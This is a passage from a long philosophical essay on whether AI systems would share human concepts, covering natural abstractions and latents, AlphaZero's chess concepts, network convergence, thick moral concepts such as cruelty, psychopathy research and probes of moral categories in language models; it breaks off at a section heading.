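*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* lists several criticisms of Davidson, including that he confuses having reason to believe that a community speaks a language with the community actually speaking one. This criticism seems even stronger for machines. A factory machine with no language could successfully run a production line and schedule the workers' breaks using internal variables that no engineer could interpret. Those variables would still affect the workers even if Davidson refused to call them concepts.

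Davidson's case against total failure does not rule out partial failure, where we can translate some of a language but not the rest. *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) reports that he used a separate argument to conclude that partial failure makes no sense either. An interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and can only begin by assuming that they are right about most things. Any mismatch that remains could be a difference in concepts or in opinion, and on Davidson's view no evidence could force us to choose between the two. Suppose the machine puts unpaid overtime and late deliveries under one heading, which the engineers translate as "supply fault". It may lack our concept of a grievance, or it may have the concept and wrongly believe that unpaid workers are a supply problem.

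Even if he is right, a machine that treats a grievance like a late delivery will handle it badly, so the engineers would want to know in advance which of their concepts the machine is likely to share.

### What two models must have in common

Some AI safety researchers think the world largely determines which concepts a mind forms. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth proposed, holds that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on some of the same abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that criticises the hypothesis, describes abstractions as relatively simple summaries that keep the information relevant for prediction. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, an atom-by-atom description of an apple would involve about 10^25 quantities, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often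 enough.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must narrow down the possible meanings almost entirely before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell then prove a theorem about when one agent can be certain that its concepts will translate into another's.

Suppose an engineer and a machine each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and both models make the same predictions about them. Each model explains the observations with its own hidden variables, called latents. The engineer wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the values of the machine's latents could work out the value of hers.

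A latent *mediates* between the observations if X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once the latent's value is known. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. A latent is *redundant* if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out its value. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it. A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate, so each agent fully explains how the two observations are connected.

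The central result is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. Call the machine's mediating latent M and the engineer's redundant latent R. We can compute R from either X₁ or X₂. Once we know M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed values are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So once we know M, R can have only one value.

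Redundancy is also necessary for the engineer's guarantee. X₁ trivially mediates, because anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by observing X₁ again. The machine might therefore use X₁ itself as its latent, and then the engineer's latent can be a function of the machine's only if X₁ alone determines her latent. The machine might equally use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine her latent too.

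The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because the molecules in either of two small, distant regions are enough to estimate it very precisely. It also mediates because molecular motion is chaotic, so someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other. A machine might have no word for temperature and explain the gas with far more elaborate variables, but those variables would still determine the temperature as long as they accounted for everything the two regions have in common.

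The theorem is still useful when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results usually agree. Someone who knows one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the result of the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. This is the redundancy error. Given the other agent's latent, the uncertainty left about the result is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. That is about 0.12 bits here, so the other agent's latent still nearly determines the result.

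This theorem is about translation and doesn't prove that a machine would use natural latents as its own concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that it would. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediating variable can, so a system with limited capacity will often do well to use it.

### Trying the theorem on anger

"This person is angry" looks like the same kind of summary. People can often recognise anger from someone's face, voice or actions, and the anger helps to explain why the three go together.

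Suppose a worker is as likely to be angry as not, and her face and voice each correctly show whether she is angry nine times in ten. Seeing her face reduces an observer's uncertainty from one bit to 0.47 bits. Even if anger mediated perfectly between face and voice, the guarantee would be twice this, 0.94 bits, which is very weak. If each cue were right 99 times in a hundred, the guarantee would be 0.16 bits. Her actions would probably be a weaker cue than either, since angry people often carry on working.

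Anger does not mediate perfectly either. Even among angry people, a furious face tends to go with a furious voice, and someone who hides her anger from the foreman will control both. A more detailed variable that included how angry she is and how hard she is trying to hide it would explain more of the connection between face and voice, but it would be harder to work out from a single glance. So for emotions, a variable that meets one condition better meets the other less well.

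Wentworth and Lorell note that their error bounds are poor if every roll of a die counts as a separate observation, and much better if the first 500 rolls form one observation and the second 500 another. Similarly, if a worker's behaviour in March is one observation and her behaviour in April another, either may be enough to reveal a quick temper or a lasting grievance about overtime. The theorem therefore supports concepts of stable traits and long-running grievances better than concepts of passing moods.

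Even then, the guarantee is only that the machine holds the information, which is closer to tracking something than to understanding it. The machine might have one enormous variable from which an engineer could calculate whether the woman at station seven was angry, yet never reason about anger itself.

The theorem also assumes that both agents predict the same observations, and an indifferent machine may not. A machine that models only what affects output, as in the work of Grimm and colleagues on value equivalence, may make no predictions about faces. It could agree with the engineer only about repair times. The theorem would then apply only to repair times, and the engineer would have to find her concept of anger in the machine's predictions about them.

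The agents must also divide up the observations in the same way. People divide observations of a factory by person, but a machine might divide them by workstation and hour. One of its units could then include three workers, while one worker's day would be spread over several units. If she carried a grievance from station to station, it would be one of many influences on each unit, and no single unit would reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

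### Abstractions and the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* treats these assumptions as central. It argues that when two systems share abstractions, this is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, will not form the concept of blue. Goals also affect which concepts a system forms. The essay illustrates this with a game in which a player can turn any pixel on a 36-pixel board black or white. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, A will probably represent the two halves, and B the rim and the middle. Neither has any use for the other's concepts, even though both see the same board.

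Wentworth replies in the comments that different senses are only a temporary obstacle, since people cannot see infrared or radio waves but found both useful once they became capable enough. He accepts that the hypothesis would be false if agents with different goals failed to converge, but only if those goals reward general competence and the agents achieve it. He expects narrower agents to use only some of the natural abstractions, which agrees with the results on narrow and general agents in the previous section. A simple factory machine that lacked the concept of anger would therefore not count against the hypothesis.

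Another commenter on the essay proposes putting both players on the same board. Player A then has to predict which pixels B will change, and the rim and the middle are the best guide. The same would happen in a factory, where people strike over unfair pay and work harder for a manager who keeps promises. Their concepts affect what happens there, so a machine that needs to predict the workers' behavior in detail has a reason to represent fairness and promises, even if it would never have invented either for its own purposes.

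Human values are a harder case. A machine that looked for patterns in records of modern people might well find human values, because they explain so much of what people do. But a machine that studied only stars, animals or even prehistoric humans would be unlikely to arrive at the values of people today. It would have been similarly hard to predict the immune system from rocks and weather, or luxury and culture from a list of species. Children, too, learn these concepts from the people around them rather than working them out from nature. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a similar view of the concept "good", guessing that different kinds of agents would not robustly converge on it but that it might be natural for an agent that has to predict humans.

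Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expects an AI's concepts to match human ones more closely on some subjects than on others. In a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he writes that it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less of a match for concepts to do with action, and the least for concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", which a machine might lack altogether if it had nothing like effort. He thinks human values also depend heavily on the thinker. One reply in the comments is that human behaviour depends on human workings too, so a good predictor of people should represent their values somewhere. That is convincing for a machine that describes people from the outside, but it doesn't show that the machine would apply the same categories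 to its own situation. Wentworth thinks there is a roughly 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right and an AI's concepts would be alien where it matters.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes an intermediate position, using an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both needed to swim fast and both started with a backbone. Octopuses hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, and they look very different. Under this hypothesis, different learners should likewise arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, but those abstractions might not persist if either changed. Aliens would probably share arithmetic, geometry and the idea of an object with us. If they lived at our scale, they might also have concepts of containers, tools and obstacles. If they studied Earth or trained on human data, they would probably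 add money, smiles and promises.

The post's main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs. But a barely visible change to a picture of an apple can make a classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and their classifications came much closer to human ones. To make one of these classifiers label an elephant as a dinosaur, an attacker had to make changes that people would also recognise, such as colouring the elephant green and adding spikes. Both kinds of classifier were trained on human data, so shared data alone had not been enough for a close match. A machine's concept of anger might likewise agree with ours in every case anyone had checked but differ in unusual ones.

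### Dogs, quarks and pawns

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers whether a machine's human-like concepts would become more alien as the machine became more capable. It argues that this is unlikely for things we perceive, such as dogs, chairs and colours, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are much more likely to change. People have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter but not their concept of a dog, and a machine that surpassed human scientists would probably continue replacing concepts in these fields. The essay also predicts that a capable machine would invent many special-purpose concepts, as people did for the pieces and moves of chess, in areas that nobody has yet thought about.

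Anger belongs in a different place on this list from punishment and promising. People see anger in faces, so the concept has something in common with the concept of a dog. But it is also part of an everyday theory of why people act as they do, and a better psychology might replace parts of that theory. Punishment and promising are more like the concept of a pawn. The machine might never invent them, but it would find them already in use around it, as player A finds the rim and the middle on a board shared with player B.

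### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

These arguments would be easier to judge with a machine that had become very good at something people have long thought about, without learning from them. AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, comes close. It learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

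McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network at many points during a million training steps. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. Some rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept, they fitted linear probes to every layer of the network, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the probes on other positions. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network to see what training had added.

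The probes recovered many of the concepts from the trained network with high but imperfect accuracy. In many cases accuracy was low until about training step 32,000 and then rose quickly. The researchers also fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a few broad concepts. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space had a detectable influence by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility had one only after step 8,000, and their influence grew substantially from step 32,000. After about 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those that beginners learn from books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He too thought it first learned what pieces are worth and later improved most in handling attacks on the king.

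This is strong evidence that a machine can arrive at human concepts without human data. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. But these concepts also influence AlphaZero's evaluations, which makes them harder to dismiss as unused by-products.

The match is incomplete, however. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as the program improved, and then harder. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers.

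AlphaZero did not always develop the same preferences when it was trained more than once. Experts now regard two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, as about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained the system four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of 86 to 89 per cent, and the other two gave the alternative 89 to 93 per cent. When two solutions are about equally good, chance in training may decide which one a machine adopts, and the same could be true of two equally useful ways of classifying workers.

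### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people can learn any concepts in the later layers that they lack. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero rated best in a position with sequences it had searched and rated worse. They then looked for simple directions in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger along the best-rated sequence, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

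Next they discarded candidates that were not both useful and new. To test usefulness, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

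Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
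| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move from Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead.

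The result is promising but weak, because only four grandmasters took part and there was no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although they think this less likely with such experienced players. They also say it isn't clear exactly what unites the puzzles for a given concept. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this looks like the partial failure of translation that Davidson discussed, since they could follow AlphaZero's ideas and use some of them, but nobody could state them in ordinary chess language.

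### Why chess is an easy case

AlphaZero and human players have the same goal. People keep a chess concept such as king safety because it helps them win, so training a machine only to win favors learning it too. People's concepts of punishment and promising help them live together, which a factory machine doesn't need to do. AlphaZero and human players also observe the whole board, already divided into the same squares and pieces, so they start with the agreement about observations that Wentworth and Lorell have to assume.

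AlphaZero also never had to deal with anything like a person. It played against itself, and no position depended on whether its opponent was tired, offended or keeping its word. McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that a programmer could write as rules about pieces on squares, and nobody has a rule like that for resentment. The chess results count against the idea that a self-taught machine must think in wholly alien terms, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would find our social concepts.

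### Convergence between networks

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing neural networks. In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared representation of the world. If this were true of all capable networks, a strong AI would be unlikely to have an entirely unique set of concepts.

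In 2026, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL revisited the evidence for this and found it more complicated. Maria Brbic, who leads the group, says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* that they kept returning to the question of what the similarity scores meant. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains that "the same" representation can mean the same geometry, the same neighbours or something weaker still. Two networks might both place anger next to resentment, for example, but differ in how far they place either from a mechanical fault. They would share neighbours but not the larger arrangement, which is what would matter to a worker whose grievance a machine had filed under supply faults.

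High scores would also have more than one explanation. Most of the networks in such comparisons learned from photographs and text that people produced, so this shared source may explain why they agree. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly argues that convergence among similar learners cannot show whether an abstraction belongs to the world or only to learners of that kind. However, learning from people may be enough for a machine's concept of a promise to match the human one, because the people who wrote the text were already making, keeping and breaking promises.

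## Whether value concepts can be learned without sharing the values

The concepts of cruelty and kindness may be harder to learn from human text than the concept of promising, because people use the words "cruel" and "kind" to condemn and praise as well as to describe. Suppose the factory machine has read thousands of accounts of cruel managers and doesn't mind cruelty at all. There are three reasons to doubt that it understands what it has read. Cruel acts may have nothing in common that someone who doesn't share human values could detect. The machine has never been hurt. And someone who is completely indifferent to cruelty may not really be judging an act to be cruel when they call it "cruel".

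### What cruel acts have in common

Cruelty is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who used it in 1985. It contrasts thick concepts with thin ones such as good, bad, right and wrong. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the person puts herself ahead of others to some degree.

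If a neutral description covered exactly the same acts as a thick word, an outsider could use the description and ignore the word's evaluation. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that "rude" has such a description, because anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude. The usual objection uses a word whose values many people reject. Someone can agree that an act is an overt sexual display and still refuse to call it lewd, because they see nothing wrong with it. This suggests that accepting a neutral description doesn't commit anyone to condemning the act, but the description could still cover the right acts, since a word can apply to something even if someone refuses to use it.

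John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that many value concepts may not split into a neutral description, which covers exactly the right cases, and an attitude towards those cases. If a concept did split this way, someone could learn which cases it covers without understanding the attitude, and McDowell thinks this is impossible. He imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider to its way of valuing things. The outsider could memorise every act the community has praised so far, but would not know which act it would praise next.

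Philosophers call the claim behind this argument *shapelessness*, which holds that the things a value word applies to have no real similarity that can be stated without value words. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which range from kicking a dog to making fun of someone sensitive or leaving a person out when sending party invitations. A spinal tap hurts more than a missed party, but it is not cruel. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a child who longs for it may be cruel, but it may be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. Sharing may still be kinder if someone has just hurt the child's feelings. Similarly, in the factory, moving someone to a quieter station is a kindness to the woman with the injured wrist, but it could humiliate a man who has just complained about safety.

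These examples show that a short neutral definition is unlikely to work. Shapelessness is a much stronger claim, because a pattern could exist and still be too complicated for anyone to write down. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell says only that he is removing a prejudice against it, and Kirchin concludes only that it may be true for all we know.

Much also depends on who counts as an outsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot even imagine their way into the sexual morality behind the word "lewd", and who might well be unable to predict how others will use it. But most people who reject that morality can predict fairly well what a prudish relative will call lewd, and an atheist can often tell what a believer will call blasphemous. They understand the evaluation without sharing it, so McDowell's argument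 supports the claim that a machine would have to learn what people have against cruelty, but not the claim that it would have to be against cruelty itself.

### Separating the description from the evaluation

Many philosophers still think that thick concepts have separate descriptive and evaluative parts. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* describes the version of this view that McDowell was attacking, in which the descriptive part has a pattern of its own, so people can master it independently of the evaluation. If this version is right, a machine could learn the descriptive part without the evaluative part.

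Stephan Burton proposed a more cautious version in 1992. He analysed "selfish" as roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Not every instance of putting oneself first is bad, and the word's meaning does not determine which ones are. The descriptive and evaluative parts are separate, but an outsider who knew only the descriptive part would misapply the word. Burton thus answers McDowell's argument about how the concept is built but accepts his point about the outsider. To use "selfish" correctly, the factory machine would need to know which instances people consider bad. It could learn this as a fact about people, just as it learns what they will pay for.

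Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object to shapelessness itself. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, they point out that our moral judgments depend heavily on descriptive information. We may judge a broken promise wrong, change our minds on learning that breaking it saved a life, and change them back on learning that many more people died as a result. People also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in much the same way as one another. That is hard to explain unless the examples share some descriptive pattern that people can pick up, even if nobody can state it. Defenders of shapelessness can answer that the shared feature is cruelty or wrongness, and that learners come to recognise that. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, concludes that these critics have given no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. We still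 think the learning argument is right that children get whatever they pick up from what they see and hear, so a machine with the same evidence is not ruled out from the start.

### Whether a successful learner refutes McDowell

McDowell thought that an outsider to the evaluative outlook that a word like "cruel" expresses could not learn to apply the word correctly to new cases. A language model that does so doesn't refute him, because he can reply that it learned the outlook together with the word. The model learned "cruel" from text full of people condemning cruelty, making excuses for it, comforting its victims and arguing about whether some act was really cruel, not from neutral descriptions.

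Whether the model has also acquired that outlook depends on what acquiring it means. Good performance on new and difficult cases is evidence that the model can work out what people would hold against an act, but not that the model itself holds those things against the act, because an indifferent but well-informed observer would give the same answers. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) draw a similar distinction in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, arguing that language models grasp morality and other social constructions "in concept" even before any training to behave well. Their argument relies on a generous theory of concepts, in which the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it. Training on text is an excellent way to acquire such connections, so their conclusion follows fairly directly from the definition. The argument will not convince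 someone who, like McDowell, thinks the connections make sense only to a being that can engage with the values.

A better test of McDowell's premise would use a network that had never read anything about values. Researchers could give it neutral descriptions of events, such as who moved where, what injuries followed and who cried for how long, and tell it only which events people call cruel. If it then classified new events as well as people do, including cases like the chocolate, it would have learned the pattern from outside. Failure would be less informative, because the pattern might be there but too complicated for that network to find. Even if the network succeeded, a defender of McDowell could say that the pattern was evaluative all along, since the labels came from people. But that objection would be about what to call the pattern, and would give no reason to think that a machine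 could not learn it.

Väyrynen gives another reason not to treat value words as a special barrier, which is that many other words also cover more than we can define in independent terms. Nobody has a good definition of "horse", "red" or "painful" that avoids the word and its close relatives, and some biological concepts, such as those for body parts, group together things that differ in their genes and cells. If a machine can learn "horse" without a definition, the lack of a definition doesn't show that it cannot learn "cruel". McDowell might accept the comparison, since he thinks that even continuing a series of numbers depends on training in a human practice. But then the claim that outsiders cannot learn the concept of cruelty is no stronger than the claim that they cannot learn arithmetic.

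### Whether the learner must have felt anything

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) gives a different reason for doubt. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. A person can learn how this works and can imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but Nagel thinks this tells her at most what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, and that only creatures with a similar enough point of view can know what it is like for the bat. Similarly, a machine without feelings might learn how pain works and still be unable to know what it is like for a worker to be in pain.

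Frank Jackson made a related argument in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, rather than learning a new fact.

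Neither argument shows that Mary or the student of bats lacks the relevant concept in every sense. Before leaving the room, Mary can explain why traffic lights use red and predict which colours a colour-blind driver will confuse. In the sense of understanding used here, she understands colour better than almost anyone. But Mary is imaginary and knows everything by stipulation, so the practical question is how much of this understanding someone without the experience can acquire.

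Marina Bedny's research group has studied this in people born blind. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups substantially agreed about everything except colour. The pattern of mistakes suggested that the blind participants inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, rather than remembering what others had told them. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people who relied on remembered descriptions would be expected to do well on it.

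In a second study from the group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim and colleagues found that blind people understand a good deal about colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also drew the same kinds of conclusion about unfamiliar objects. The blind participants therefore lacked some of the facts people learn by looking, but they understood what colours depend on and what people use them for.

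The machine might know about pain in much the same way. It could work out that a wrist injury gets worse with repetition, that people hide injuries when they fear losing hours, and that mocking someone for wincing is cruel. It might also miss things that people know from having a wrist. However, people born blind have bodies, feelings and four other senses, and they can reason from what they have felt. A language model trained only on text has none of this. The studies show that a person can gain such knowledge without one kind of experience, but they leave open whether a learner could gain it without any.

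Xu and colleagues tested language models more directly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025). They compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from large groups of people. The models came closest to people on features that depend little on the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. They did worse on sensory features and worst on action features, such as how much a person uses their hands with the thing. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. The results are fairly good news for value concepts, because text conveys well whether people welcome or dislike something. But rating a word as unpleasant requires much less than judging whether a particular act is cruel. The models' weaker grasp of the body could also matter in the factory,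 where a machine might underestimate how much a certain movement hurts after eight hours because few people have written about it.

### Whether the learner must be moved

Motivational internalists hold that part of judging an act wrong is being moved, at least a little, to avoid it. Externalists deny this. If internalism is true, a machine indifferent to cruelty might sort right acts from wrong ones perfectly and still make no moral judgments.

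Externalists usually appeal to the amoralist, a person who knows what is right and wrong and does not care. One internalist reply is that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas, so that by "wrong" he means "what other people call wrong". David Brink rejected this reply in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He pointed out that an amoralist could disagree with other people about what morality requires and still ask why he should care, in which case he is not simply reporting what they say.

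In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith responded by comparing the amoralist to someone blind from birth who is connected to a machine that lets her feel, through her skin, how surfaces reflect light. She applies colour words as reliably as sighted people do. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered these words, while others would disagree because they think mastery requires the right visual experiences. Smith argued that her reliability can't settle this dispute, and that an amoralist's reliability likewise can't show that he makes real moral judgments. He thought that amoralists try to make moral judgments and fail.

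The comparison shows that correct use of moral words is not enough to refute internalism, but it doesn't establish internalism either, since an externalist can say that colour words are tied to experience in a way that moral words are not tied to motivation. Bedny's group also found that people born blind can explain why stop signs share a colour, and it would be odd to say that someone who can do this has no concept of colour. Likewise, an amoralist who can explain why a practical joke was cruel, and can disagree with his neighbours about it for good reasons, has much more than a reliable habit of labelling. By the definition used here he understands cruelty, and Smith and Brink disagree about whether what he does with that understanding counts as judging.

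Internalism also allows exceptions. In Smith's version, someone who judges that an act is right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. A person too depressed to be moved by anything is therefore not a counterexample. This makes the view more believable but much harder to test by looking for people who know what is right and do not care.

### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy, a disorder that includes shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, is the closest thing to a real case of learning value concepts without sharing the values. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair compared ten offenders with psychopathy and ten without it. He asked them whether certain acts would still be wrong if there were no rule against them. Some of the acts hurt someone, such as one child hitting another, and others only broke a convention, such as talking in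 class. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but talking in class would not. The psychopaths did not make this distinction, and they were less likely to mention harm to the victim when explaining their answers.

This may be weaker evidence than it seems that people who do not care about victims also fail to understand what makes harming them wrong. Blair had predicted that the psychopaths would treat hitting as merely against the rules, but they instead treated breaches of convention as wrong whatever the rules were. He suggested that they may have wanted to convince him that they had reformed, in which case their answers are a poor guide to what they understood.

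Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser reached the opposite conclusion in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 offenders without it and 35 people who were neither offenders nor psychopaths. All three groups thought causing harm through physical contact was less acceptable than causing it from a distance, even when both would save more lives, and the psychopaths' answers followed the same pattern as the others'. With only 14 psychopaths, however, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also used a different task from Blair's, and someone could judge the dilemmas normally without being able to distinguish morality from convention.

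In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of Blair's task. To prevent the prisoners from calling every act wrong, the researchers told them how many of the acts people had judged to be wrong even without a rule, and asked them to say which. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict his accuracy, but his IQ and some components of the score did. This is the strongest of the three studies because it is the largest and removes the most likely reason for Blair's result. It suggests that people with very little concern for others can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

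An internalist can object that the prisoners only had to know which acts other people consider wrong, which is what amoralists know according to the reply about inverted commas. The study cannot rule this out. Psychopaths are also far from complete outsiders, since they have been hurt and insulted, have wants of their own, and grew up among people who explained morality to them. The evidence makes it plausible that understanding can survive with very little caring, but it doesn't show that a learner could acquire it without ever having cared about anything.

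### Moral categories inside language models

Language models have no childhood and no injuries, and researchers can examine their internal activity. Much of this work uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides human moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models, seven with only pretraining and seven with post-training as well. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each of the five original foundations. For each foundation, they found the direction in the model's internal activity that separated it from the others. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had sorted by foundation, and measured how far each post lay along each direction.

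The directions worked on the new posts in all 35 combinations of a pretrained model and a foundation, but the separation was sometimes slight. To count as working, a direction only had to rank a relevant post above a comparison post a little more than 55 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Post-training made care more distinct in one Llama model and made all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model. In most cases, then, the models learned about these categories by predicting text, before any developer trained them to behave well.

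Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations, this raised or lowered the model's score for the matching foundation in proportion to the amount added, which shows that the information affects what the model writes. Within care, they found separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. These results are good evidence of tracking but not yet of understanding, because a model could recognise the subject of a post, and rate care as more important when the care direction is added, without being able to work out why a particular act was uncaring.

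We might expect a model that understood these categories to also represent how they relate to one another. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested this in three OLMo models. For each of six moral foundations, he trained a probe on 32 pairs of similar sentences, one moral and one neutral. He then compared the directions the probes found using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the smallest model, the average similarity was about 0.26 between foundations but only 0.013 between six non-moral contrasts, such as past versus present tense. The foundations were therefore clearly distinct but had something in common.

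It isn't clear whether the foundations share something like "this matters morally" or just "this is upsetting". Moral sentences are usually more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not compare them with emotional sentences that aren't moral, which would separate the two possibilities.

The model also did not group the foundations as the theory predicts. According to the theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. In the smallest model, the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which appeared in 10 of 16 layers. This is weak evidence against the predicted grouping. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have had a one in ten probability of arising by chance, which is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. Still, the predicted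 grouping ranked no higher than fourth out of ten in any layer.

Moral dilemmas provided a little evidence that the model combines its categories. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more of agony, so care conflicts with authority. The directions for the two foundations in a dilemma accounted for about 12 per cent of the dilemma's own direction, compared with about 4 per cent for unrelated foundations. Recombining parts is one mark of having a concept, but most of the dilemma's direction came from elsewhere. The probes also only had to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so the model never had to reason about what the nurse should do. This study, too, shows that the models track moral categories, with some structure among them.

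### Confusing one kind of good with another

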